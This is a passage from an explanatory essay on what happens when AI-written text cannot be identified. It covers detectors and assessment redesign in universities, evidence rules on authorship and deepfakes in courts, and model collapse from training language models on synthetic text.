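Teachers may also suspect some students more readily than others. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey relies on the teenagers' own accounts, and the figures don't separate accusations based on software from those based on a hunch. Teachers' suspicions could still help explain the gap, because teachers usually know a student's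 race and detectors don't have that information.

Where the rules forbid all AI help, using a tested detector as one clue seems better for now than banning detectors. If students are allowed to have a model polish their prose, a flag is a weak reason to accuse anyone, because the permitted polishing could have caused it. A university that won't test its detector or give students a proper hearing would do less harm by switching it off.

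### If accuracy falls for good

If detectors permanently lost their accuracy, the case for using them as a clue would disappear. Suppose 12% of essays were synthetic, and a detector flagged 6% of those and 5% of human essays. A flag would raise the probability that an essay was synthetic from 12% to 14%. Universities that still treated flags as a reason to investigate would be choosing students almost at random and then asking them to defend themselves. Universities that use detectors as clues therefore need to test them regularly and agree on the point at which they will stop using them.

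A ban would remove that harm but leave teachers to rely on their own impressions. The statistical limit on detectors applies equally to a person who judges only the wording, so the impression that an essay "doesn't sound like a student" would become evidence as weak as a detector's score. A teacher who knows a student's earlier work has more to go on, but a sudden change in style could come from a tutor or from practice, and a model can imitate the old style. Invented sources or a student's inability to explain the essay would still be good grounds for an inquiry. They are evidence of careless or poorly understood work, which a university can penalise without proving that AI wrote it.

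Editors can reject a submission they suspect is AI-written without telling the writer why. Neil Clarke of *Clarkesworld* told NPR that a suspicious submission "should end in rejection, not an accusation". This spares writers the public disputes that several novelists faced in 2026, but a writer rejected because of a mistaken suspicion may never learn of it, and so gets no chance to reply. Universities can't do the same, because they have to grade their students' work. If they can't identify AI-written work, they have to either accept that some students will get credit for it or change what they ask students to do.

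## Teaching and examining without detectors

A university that can't tell who wrote an essay can still assess students by watching them use the skills the essay was meant to test. Teachers disagree about how much of an education they can test this way and what happens to the skills they can't test this way.

### Why an essay was evidence of skill

Assessment validity is how well a mark supports the conclusion people draw from it. A good mark for a history essay is supposed to mean that the student can weigh sources and build an argument. It used to mean that fairly reliably, because students who lacked those skills could rarely produce a good essay unless another person wrote it for them.

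Suppose half of a class can build an argument. Of those students, 90% hand in a good essay, compared with 10% of the others. A student with a good essay then has a 90% chance of having the skill. If half of the less skilled students start using a model that writes as well as their skilled classmates, that chance drops to 64%. If all of them do, it drops to 50%, the same as for a student picked at random from the class.

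A university cares who wrote an essay mainly because it uses the essay as evidence of the student's skill. If it has better evidence of that skill, it may not need to know who wrote the essay.

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) showed how weak take-home exams had become as evidence of a student's own work. In summer 2023 the researchers created 33 fake student accounts at the University of Reading and submitted 63 GPT-4 answers to take-home exams in five psychology modules. They used a standard prompt for each type of exam and did not edit the output. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, flagged four of the 63 answers and mentioned AI in only two cases. On average, the AI answers scored about half a degree class higher than those of real students. In the final-year module they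 scored lower than most students' answers, but only three were submitted.

The exam software had no AI detector, and a current one would probably catch many unedited GPT-4 essays, so the study is a poor guide to detection today. It does give a reasonable idea of what would happen at a university whose detectors had stopped working, although newer models would write better answers.

### Comparing watched and unwatched work

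None of the later studies randomly assigned students to supervised or unsupervised tests, so other differences between homework and exams could explain part of their results. *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (2025) followed 41 students on a Python course, who averaged 88.7 on homework, where they could use AI, and about 26 points less in a supervised exam. Some of that gap would exist without AI, because homework allows more time.

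*Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) examined whether students who did well on homework also did well in exams. The correlation was about 0.50 in business calculus but only 0.19 to 0.29 in a more advanced calculus course, so homework accounted for about a quarter of the variation in exam marks in the first course and 4% to 8% in the second. The paper attributes the difference to AI, which may be right, but the courses also differ in content and students.

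*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) has a better design. It compares the time students spent on maths word problems, which a chatbot can easily answer, with the time they spent on graph problems, which are harder to give to a chatbot. After ChatGPT came out, time on the word problems fell by a total of 11.6% relative to the graph problems in unsupervised tests, but didn't change in supervised ones. If students had got better at word problems, they should have sped up in both settings, so AI use is the most likely explanation.

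### What schools and universities are doing

According to surveys cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), between two-thirds and 90% of high school and college students use AI for schoolwork, including in permitted ways. Many educators have stopped assigning take-home writing because it is so hard to police, according to a *New York Times* report by Dana Goldstein quoted in Ravitch (2026). Princeton scheduled 168 take-home final exams in spring 2025 and 49 a year later, according to *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026). In *‘Did a student write this?’*, the commentator Pare (2026) argues for a return to writing on paper, citing Rose Horowitch's claim in *The Atlantic* that generative AI is "the first tool to threaten the continued existence of writing".

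Several universities have also given up their detectors, though not always because of doubts about accuracy. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports that Yale has disabled Turnitin's AI detector and that Washington State University cancelled its detection contract in February, partly over false flags. Arcadia University gave up its detector because of new contract terms, according to its *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026). Luckhurst's *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (2026) reports that Newcastle and Southampton are leaving Turnitin altogether over how it might use students' work. Westminster, which is also leaving, criticised the detector's results as "probabilistic rather than conclusive". University College London joined other universities in reviewing its use of Turnitin in November, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin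 use amid AI training concerns* (2026).

### Ways to redesign the work

Teachers who stop relying on unsupervised essays have several replacements, and a model can still help a student cheat in some of them.

| Format | What the teacher sees | How a model could still do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised writing | The student writing in the room | Through a hidden phone |
| Oral exam | The student answering questions | With difficulty in person, more easily online |
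| Defence of submitted work | An essay, then the student explaining it | By writing the essay, which the student must then understand |
| Staged assignment | An outline, drafts and a final version | By writing each stage in turn |
| Openly AI-assisted task | Work done with any tool | The task allows it |

Supervised writing requires class time and control over phones. Meghan Hyland, a high school English teacher near New York City, realised that students were using AI on their phones in the bathroom, and now makes them leave the phones behind. *How teachers are remaking classrooms for the AI age* (Coster, 2026) also describes a San Francisco teacher, Rusty Shabe, who gives seventh-graders a month of class time for one essay. Another teacher in the city, Tristen Chang, has replaced take-home essays with oral exams. She asks sixth-graders 15 questions about a book's plot, characters and themes,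 and some finish in five minutes.

In a defence, the student hands in an essay and then answers questions about it, such as why she trusted one source over another or how her argument would apply to a new case. A student who has studied a model's essay closely enough to answer well has learned something, but the teacher still doesn't know whether she could have planned and written it herself. The answers also need to count for most of the marks, or a polished essay will earn a good grade even if the answers are poor.

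Staged assignments make it harder to leave everything to the last night. They have the same weakness as other records of drafts, because a student can ask a model for an outline in week two and a rough version in week four.

Some teachers look for questions that models can't answer. Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, suggest using news stories from after a model's training data ends, and Pian Rockfeld, a teacher in the Bronx, assigns scholarly articles behind paywalls. These methods probably won't work for long, since many chatbots can search the web and a student with access to an article can paste it in.

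Other teachers allow AI openly. In one exercise that Marina and colleagues describe, students submit their own text and an AI-corrected version, with comments on any mistakes the AI made and anything they are unsure about. A newspaper column, which Taibbi (2026) quotes and attacks in *Writing is Good (He Said Controversially)*, reports that Joe Cruz, a philosophy professor at Williams College, let students use AI on their final essays within set guidelines and found the results reassuring. He was reassured partly because he never suspected that AI had written the substance of an essay. If AI text were impossible to identify, his lack of suspicion would be very weak evidence that students had written the substance themselves. An openly AI-assisted task can show how well someone works with a model, but not what they can do alone.

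### Sydney's two lanes

Under its policy, the University of Sydney aims to put every assessment into one of two lanes. In Lane 1, called "secure", staff supervise students in person and control any use of AI. In Lane 2, called "open", students work unsupervised with whatever tools help them.

A history student might write a research essay at home for Lane 2, using a model to find sources and criticise her drafts. Her teacher can't forbid this or limit it to certain uses. Bridgeman and Liu (2025), in *Sydney Uni students will use ChatGPT, so let’s teach them how*, say the University of Sydney has in effect "banned the banning of AI" in open tasks. For Lane 1, she would have to show what she knows in person, for example in an oral assessment, a demonstration or an exam. The university's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* places these secure checks mainly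 at the level of the whole degree, so not every unit needs one.

The policy has no intermediate rules such as "use AI only for ideas", because nobody could enforce them on work done at home. This is its most debatable feature while detectors still work, since a good one could help a teacher enforce a ban on fully AI-written essays. If detection failed permanently, there would be little reason to object to it.

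*Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025), guidance for Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, calls it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty. It adds that allowing any AI use in a task usually means allowing it for the whole task.

Lodge and colleagues describe three approaches. A university can place secure assessments at chosen points across a degree. This requires fewer assessments but a lot of coordination between teachers, and it suits medicine better than a degree in which students choose most of their units. The university can instead put a secure task in every unit and make students pass it, which is quicker to introduce but creates more work and depends on dozens of teachers each running a sound test. It can also combine the two, for example by securing a group of core units together. They consider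 the whole-degree approach the most complete response, though they found few successful examples in flexible degrees.

### What watching costs

Oral exams are hard to scale because examiners' hours grow with the number of students. Examining 300 students for half an hour each takes 150 hours. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), which proposes exams by chat with a language model, finds this limit throughout earlier research on oral exams in computing. It also notes that examiners need a script to stay consistent.

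AI examiners could make oral exams cheaper. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) reports on exams in which a voice model questioned students and language models graded them. The voice service was covered by a $99-a-month subscription, and grading added $0.29 to $0.96 per exam. At the voice service's full price, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40, or $3,400 for 1,000 students, compared with about $25,000 for two human graders. Writing a new exam and its marking guide also took four to eight hours.

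At those rates, one exam in each of 24 units would cost about $600 per student with human graders and $82 with AI. Six exams spread across the degree would cost $150 with human graders and $20 with AI. These figures don't include a room or invigilators. A university might still have to pay invigilators, because a student taking the exam alone at home could have a second model suggest answers. The University of Sydney's *TL;DR* lists online oral exams among the formats that AI puts at risk.

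### Who finds supervised work harder

Supervised tests also make some students anxious. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* cites a 1988 synthesis of 562 studies, in which test anxiety had a correlation of −0.29 with scores on aptitude and achievement tests and −0.15 with course grades. Anxiety accounts for at most about 8% of the variation in test scores, although an average can hide a few students who freeze completely. Familiarity may help, since stress fell after the first oral exam in computing courses with hundreds of students. A practice round that doesn't count therefore seems worth the time.

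Disabled students may lose more. *The off-ramp*, a critique of Sydney's policy, argues that the policy will roll back inclusive education because only secure assessments will count as grounds for awarding a degree. A student with chronic pain can write a take-home essay on her good days without telling anyone about her condition. For a supervised exam, she may have to disclose it and apply for adjustments. A choice between written and oral exams could help students who stammer or can't hold a pen, but it still wouldn't let them choose when to work.

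Lodge and colleagues advise universities to think carefully about degrees that rely entirely on online assessment, partly because of deepfakes. Distance learners who live near an exam centre could sit their exams in person, but a parent in a remote town might have to travel for a day to sit a two-hour test.

### The long essay

Long independent writing is the hardest kind of work to replace with supervised tasks. In *The Cures for AI Are Killing Us*, Genovese (2026) imagines an English department reading graduate applications in 2030. The applicants wrote their own samples, but their arguments lose coherence after a few pages because their teachers had replaced long essays with short handwritten exercises.

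The worry is plausible. A 5,000-word research essay might take 60 hours of reading, planning and rewriting, while a university course might meet for only 36 hours, so a teacher couldn't watch the whole process even by using every class for it. Sydney can keep such essays in Lane 2, but a good one no longer shows that the student could have written it unaided. A defence would test whether the student understands the essay, but not whether they could have written it alone. If AI text can't be identified, universities will probably find long independent writing the hardest skill to certify.

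Teachers could still teach essay writing. Marina and colleagues argue that writing is how people learn to think clearly, because putting an idea on the page exposes its gaps. If that's right, an essay can be useful practice even when its mark isn't evidence of the student's ability, and a teacher could comment on it without grading it. Students would then have much less reason to submit a model's work. Marina and colleagues don't go as far as dropping grades. They suggest, among other things, grading each student's progress from an early writing sample, though that rewards anyone who writes the first sample badly on purpose.

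Cruz doubts the premise, calling the evidence that writing is the best way to develop thought "thin at best". The evidence that unaided practice matters is better. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), students learning mathematical proof got access to an AI tutor at different times. Early access raised homework scores by 2.7 points, but the benefit didn't carry over to exams. Essays may work differently from proofs, but a student who lets a model do the hard part of an ungraded essay probably won't learn much from it either.

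Busy students may also skip work that earns no marks. A teacher could give them a reason to do it by setting several ungraded essays and then a supervised one on a related question, so that the practice helps them in the exam. That would work for an argument of two or three pages, but a twenty-page one is too long for an exam, so the teacher would have to persuade students that it was worth writing anyway.

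## Evidence and authorship in court

Unlike universities, which can change the work they set, courts have to decide cases using existing documents. If nobody could tell AI-written text from human writing, most cases would change little, because the parties usually disagree about who sent a document or whether it is true, and courts rarely settle either question from the wording alone. Cases would be harder where the law depends on a human author, as in copyright, or where a witness is supposed to use her own words.

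### Who sent the email

In US federal courts, whoever offers a document as evidence must authenticate it under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence by showing that it is what they say it is. The threshold is low because the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the document genuine. The jury then decides whether it is.

Suppose Dana is suing her former business partner, Mark, and gets an email from his account that says, "Drop the case or the warehouse burns." Prosecutors charge Mark with making a threat, and he says someone else wrote it. The table shows the evidence they might use against him and how well it would work if AI text were impossible to identify.

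| Evidence | What it suggests | If AI text can't be identified |
|---|---|---|
| The email provider's login records | Someone used the account from Mark's home connection | Unaffected |
| A copy in the sent folder on his phone | The email came from his phone | Unaffected |
| A friend who saw him send it | Mark sent it | Unaffected |
| A detail that few people knew | The sender knew Mark's business | Mostly unaffected, though someone who had read his mail could give the detail to a model |
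| His favourite phrases and usual misspellings | The writer sounds like Mark | Much weaker |
| An expert's comparison with his old emails | The writer's habits match Mark's | Much weaker |

The login records and Dana's testimony that she had always written to Mark at that address would probably be enough to put the email before a jury.

Rule 901 also lets a court consider a document's distinctive characteristics, including its style, along with the circumstances. Forensic stylometry makes this more systematic by comparing measurable habits, such as punctuation and the frequency of common words. Say an email by Mark would match his usual style 90% of the time, and one by another suspect would match it 1% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that Mark wrote the email by 90. But if there is a 20% chance that another suspect would have a model imitate Mark's old emails, and the imitation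 would match as often as his own writing does, a match multiplies the odds by only

$$\frac{0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.01} \approx 4.8.$$

A mismatch would become weaker evidence for Mark too, since he could have asked a model to write the threat in someone else's style.

Even before language models, writing style was often more useful as a lead than as proof of authorship. In 1996 it helped the FBI get a warrant to search the cabin of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose brother had recognised his writing in a published manifesto. Agents then found a bomb and the manifesto's original manuscript in the cabin.

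None of the evidence in the table shows whether Mark had a model draft the email, but that would hardly matter. If he read the threat and sent it, he is responsible for it, whoever chose the words. A court would find it harder to decide what he had done if he claimed that an AI agent with access to his account had sent the email without being told to. The court would then need his instructions to the agent and a log of its actions.

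Federal prosecutors have begun to ask companies for records of this kind. On 3 December, Attorney General Todd Blanche told them to consider whether a company's records reliably show what people instructed an AI system to do and what it then did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*). He also told them to ask companies to justify arrangements under which the AI provider doesn't store prompts and outputs. The guidance creates no new legal duty to keep records, so some companies may still not have them.

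Courts have good reason not to rely on how a document reads. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, sorted 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages into authentic and AI-generated. They did worse than chance on text and too often dismissed genuine passages as fabricated. Legal training didn't help, and confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. With so few items, the result for text may depend heavily on which passages the researchers picked. Still, it suggests that a jury asked whether Mark's email "sounds like AI" could easily reject it even if it were genuine.

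### A detector's score as expert evidence

A detector would be more relevant if a publisher sued a novelist for breaking a promise not to use AI. The publisher might then hire an expert to testify that a detector had flagged the book.

Rule 702 would require the publisher to show that the expert's opinion is more likely than not the product of reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court said judges could ask whether a method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known error rate is, and whether other experts in the field accept it.

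A good detector would do fairly well on testing, since the best ones flagged almost no human writing in the Epoch AI and University of Chicago tests. But those human passages were written before ChatGPT, and the judge would want to know the error rate on recent novels, perhaps by authors writing in a second language. The expert would also have to rule out permitted editing as the cause of the flag. A score for Mark's seven-word email would be far less reliable than one for a novel, because the detector would have so little text to analyze.

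The expert might also be unable to explain the score. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) warns that courts may exclude an opinion if the expert doesn't understand how an AI tool reached its output. How commercial detectors work is largely secret, and companies replace them often, so an opposing expert might be unable to reproduce an old score. Acceptance is mixed, and some universities have dropped detectors that others still use.

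No US court appears to have ruled on whether an AI-text detector's score satisfies Rule 702. The student lawsuits come closest, but as GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths* points out, they were decided on whether the procedure was fair, not on whether detectors are scientifically valid.

State courts have rejected other kinds of AI output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Committee Agenda Book* (2025) discusses *Puloka* (Washington State) and *Weber* (New York). Both courts applied the older *Frye* test, which requires that the relevant scientific community generally accept a method, and found no such acceptance. *Puloka* concerned software-enhanced video. In *Weber*, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation, and when the court put a similar question to Copilot on three computers, it got three slightly different answers. Results from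 a detector with published error rates would be easier to admit as evidence than the enhanced video or Copilot's answers.

In 2026, a judge could reasonably let the publisher introduce a well-tested detector's score for the whole book, provided the expert explained the detector's limits. If detectors permanently stopped working, their error rate would be a reason to exclude the score, because a flag would be almost no evidence of AI use and could mislead a jury. The publisher would then have to rely on chat logs, drafts and the novelist's answers under oath.

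### The proposed rule on AI output

Rule 702 governs expert testimony, but a party could try to avoid it by printing a detector's score and having an office assistant testify to running the software. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, published the first version of its proposed rule on AI output in August 2025. Its chair, the federal judge Jesse Furman, set out a revised text in May 2026. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that, under the revision, AI output offered without an expert would have to meet the same four requirements as an expert's opinion. It would have to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The party offering it would have to give notice and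 would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough.

The proposed note to judges suggests checks that would suit a detector well, including whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether the tests resembled the case at hand, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output.

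The American College of Trial Lawyers supports proposed Rule 707 because AI output often works like expert testimony, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association calls the rule redundant because existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that the original term "machine-generated" covered technologies that aren't AI, and that the rule could encourage weak evidence by seeming to allow it without an expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that courts can already admit such evidence without an expert, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

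Roth's reply seems right, and the revision meets part of the foundation's objection by covering only "artificial intelligence" and normally requiring an expert. It's less clear how often the problem comes up. One witness in U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had found no case of anyone offering a generative model's conclusions without an expert. But the proposed rule also covers other kinds of AI, and Furman records that the American Civil Liberties Union and others said courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

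The committee didn't send the revised rule out for comment in May, choosing to consult technology experts first. Any version of the rule was then more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

### The draft rule on fabricated evidence

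The committee has also drafted, but not approved, Rule 901(c), a provision on deepfakes that would cover text as well as images and recordings. A party who claimed that generative AI had fabricated an item would first need to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets.

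Mark couldn't trigger this inquiry just by calling the email a deepfake. Judges can also stop lawyers from exploiting the liar's dividend by suggesting that nobody can trust any document. Furman cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court agreed that a defendant couldn't show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, because he hadn't connected the demonstration to his own case.

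In September the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, proposed a list of facts that could support a claim that an item of evidence was fabricated. The list includes odd metadata, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the item, and independent evidence that contradicts it. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, counts at most two of the eight facts as visible or audible in the item itself. The list would therefore still be useful if nobody could recognise AI text.

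The rule's focus on AI suits text less well, because a person can forge an email by hand or use a model to draft a genuine one. If Mark's rival had faked the threat, Mark would get the stricter test only if he had evidence that the rival used generative AI, even though a hand-typed forgery would harm him just as much. For text, the rule would make more sense if it applied to any forgery that the challenger had good reason to suspect.

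Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, who ran the study of 1,783 adults, would make the inquiry easier to start. They would require a "specific, articulable basis" for suspecting AI. The judge would then routinely consider the item's history and technical tests, but no single tool would decide the matter. This would help people who suspect a forgery but cannot access the original file, though it would also make it cheaper for a wealthy party to burden an opponent with challenges to genuine messages.

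The committee's main reason for waiting is that few judges have seen the problem. Brinsa reports that 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a January 2026 survey had seen someone challenge a photo, video or recording as a deepfake. Those figures leave out disputes about text and fakes that nobody questioned. In one federal case in Texas, prosecutors indicted someone based on fabricated recordings from an informant. This became public only when the informant was sentenced for obstructing justice. No one has established that AI made the recordings.

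Canadian courts use a similar low threshold for electronic documents. The person offering a document must provide evidence capable of showing that it is genuine. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that lawyers there expect more deepfakes and more false claims that real evidence is fake.

### False citations

When a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist, courts already don't need to determine whether a model, a trainee or the lawyer invented it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that the claims have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it.

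The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but lawyers had to make sure their filings were accurate. Penalties can now be harsher. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Three of his filings had relied on inaccurate and fictitious citations.

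The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about AI-invented material in court filings, which held several hundred cases by late 2025. Penalties evidently haven't stopped people from filing such material. But courts can impose them without AI detectors, because anyone with access to a legal database can check in a minute or two whether a cited case exists.

Connecticut's state judges require everyone who files documents, including people without lawyers, to verify any citations and evidence that generative AI produced. According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, violators risk sanctions that could end their case. If AI text were impossible to identify, the simplest version of this rule would require filers to verify every citation, whether or not AI produced it.

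This approach works less well against false statements of fact that only the client could check. A lawyer can look up a precedent but can't confirm that a client really remembers the car being blue.

### A witness's own words

A witness statement is supposed to record what the witness remembers, so a court has reason to care who chose the words. England's civil courts require a written statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. Lawyers there have long been tempted to polish statements, and a language model makes that easier. It can also add a plausible detail that the witness never mentioned.

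In early 2026, a working group of England's Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, proposed that lawyers declare that AI hadn't generated the content of witness statements for trial. For legal arguments, it relied on the named lawyer's professional responsibility. This distinction makes sense because a judge can assess a legal argument without knowing who wrote it, while a witness statement is useful only if it reflects the witness's memory.

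A declaration doesn't require anyone to recognise AI text, but it depends on honesty. The other side's lawyer can also question the witness in court, where she can't use a chatbot. If she can't explain a phrase in her statement, she may have to admit that it isn't hers. Questioning works less well if she has read the polished version so often that she believes she remembers the added details.

Experts have more freedom to use tools, but they must be able to defend their opinions. Winston's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* describes how a New York federal court allowed an expert's testimony because he had used ChatGPT only to confirm an opinion he had already formed. In a Minnesota lawsuit about deepfakes, a misinformation expert's declaration cited papers that didn't exist. Dechert (2024) reported the challenge to the declaration, which the judge excluded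 in January 2025.

Another federal court was more lenient. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes its ruling that an expert, Dr. Sawyer, should not have his opinions excluded over invented sources, because his scientific method was otherwise reliable. The other side could question him about the sources at trial. In both cases, false citations showed that something was wrong. If an expert let a model write the report but checked every source, the report might never arouse suspicion, and the court would depend on questioning to find out whether the opinion was the expert's own.

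### Laws that depend on AI origin

A court has to decide whether AI was used if a party must prove it, as can happen under criminal laws against deepfakes. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in the state's first deepfake prosecution. In *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap as Canada weighs AI-era legal*, Sandle (2026) connects the acquittal with the difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated, although the verdict doesn't reveal the jury's reasons. Legislators could make such cases easier to prove by banning harmful impersonation by any method.

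Copyright is harder to redesign because US law protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register an image that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler said his AI system had made on its own. His application named the system as the sole author, so the court didn't have to work out where the image came from.

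The Office applies the same principle to text. Its 2023 guidance requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and to describe what a person contributed. In a 2025 report, the Office concluded that prompting a model generally doesn't give someone enough control over the output to make them its author. A person can still hold copyright in sentences they wrote, or in a creative selection and arrangement of the model's sentences. In 2024 the Office registered Elisa Shupe's novel, protecting her selection and arrangement of the AI-generated text but not the individual sentences.

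The US Copyright Office depends almost entirely on what applicants tell it. It first registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* without knowing that an AI system had made the pictures. It found out from the author's social media posts and in 2023 replaced the registration with a narrower one. Disclosing the use of AI reduces an author's protection, and an author who doesn't disclose it has a good chance of getting full protection. Lying on an application is a crime, but the maximum fine is $2,500. A court can also disregard the registration if the Office would have refused it had it known the truth.

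The question of whether a model wrote a text would then come up mainly when an author sued someone for copying. Suppose a website owner republishes an AI-written romance novel that a novelist registered as her own work. If she registered it within five years of publication, the court presumes that the copyright is valid, and the website owner has to produce evidence that a model wrote the book. If the text itself couldn't show this, he would need her chat logs, her working files or an admission under oath. If she had deleted the logs and was prepared to lie, she would probably win, and she would in practice own text that the law lets anyone copy.

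## Training models on text of unknown origin

A company that trains a language model collects trillions of words from the web and can't investigate the origin of each page. Some of those pages were generated by earlier models. If developers can't filter them out, every new model will be trained partly on its predecessors' output. Some researchers expect this to cause model collapse, in which models lose quality or variety as each is trained on the output of earlier ones. Others think the worst forecasts come from experiments that don't resemble the web.

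### How copying loses information

Suppose adult heights follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, and the first "model" estimates its mean and variance from the heights of 100 people. That model generates 100 artificial heights, a second model estimates the mean and variance from those, and so on, so only the first model uses real people's heights.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so with 100 heights the estimate averages only 99% of the true variance. After $t$ generations the expected variance is

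$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = 0.99^t\,\sigma_0^2,$$

which is half the original after about 69 generations. Very tall and very short people gradually disappear from the imaginary population.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but gains and losses don't cancel, since a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that with a fixed sample size the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. In the height example, a typical run loses half its variance in about 68 generations, while a few runs with unusually large variances keep the average up. Without the correction, a typical run loses half its variance in about 34 generations.

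Larger samples greatly slow the loss of variance. With 10,000 heights per generation, the expected variance takes about 6,900 generations to halve. If the sample started at 100 heights and doubled every generation, the expected variance would never fall below about 98% of its original value.

Rare words and facts can disappear when models train on text written by earlier models. A word that makes up one in a million words has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a million words. A model that only copied the frequencies in that sample would never produce the word, so later models trained only on its output couldn't learn it. Real language models can guess at combinations they haven't seen, so they lose rare content less abruptly. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually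 has much less variety.

### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125M, a small language model released by Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then had it read each block of 64 tokens and write the next 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They repeated this for nine generations.

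The model trained on real articles had a perplexity of 34 (lower is better) on Wikipedia text that wasn't in its training data. Models trained only on generated text did worse by 20 to 28 points. When each generation of models was also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. Without those articles, a ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

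The way Shumailov and colleagues generated text probably made the collapse look worse than it would be on the web. They used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and tends to produce repetitive prose. Developers rarely use it for open-ended writing. When the researchers penalised repetition, later models got even worse, so repetition alone doesn't explain the result. But Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, found that the effect varied greatly with how the text was generated. After nine rounds of purely synthetic training, the perplexity of SmolLM2, a small model, rose from 13 to 89 with beam search, but only to 15 when the model picked words at random according to their probabilities. For the older GPT-2, it rose from 29 to 78 with beam search and to 59 with random picks.

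### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

In the main experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, each new dataset replaced the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that real data doesn't disappear when a new model comes out. They trained a series of small language models from scratch on children's stories, and each model generated new stories for training the next. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story when the new stories replaced the old ones, but later models did as well as the first or better when the new stories were added to the old ones.

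They also proved a version of this for linear regression, which fits $d$ unknown coefficients to noisy examples. Each generation adds $T$ examples labelled by the previous model, with fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If new data replaces old, the error after $n$ generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n.$$

If the data accumulates, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the fit by only $1/i$ as much, and contributes $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error:

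$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

Since $\pi^2/6$ is about 1.64, the error never grows by more than 64%, however many generations follow. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's. The middle column covers the case where developers discard the old data but generate a larger synthetic dataset each time.

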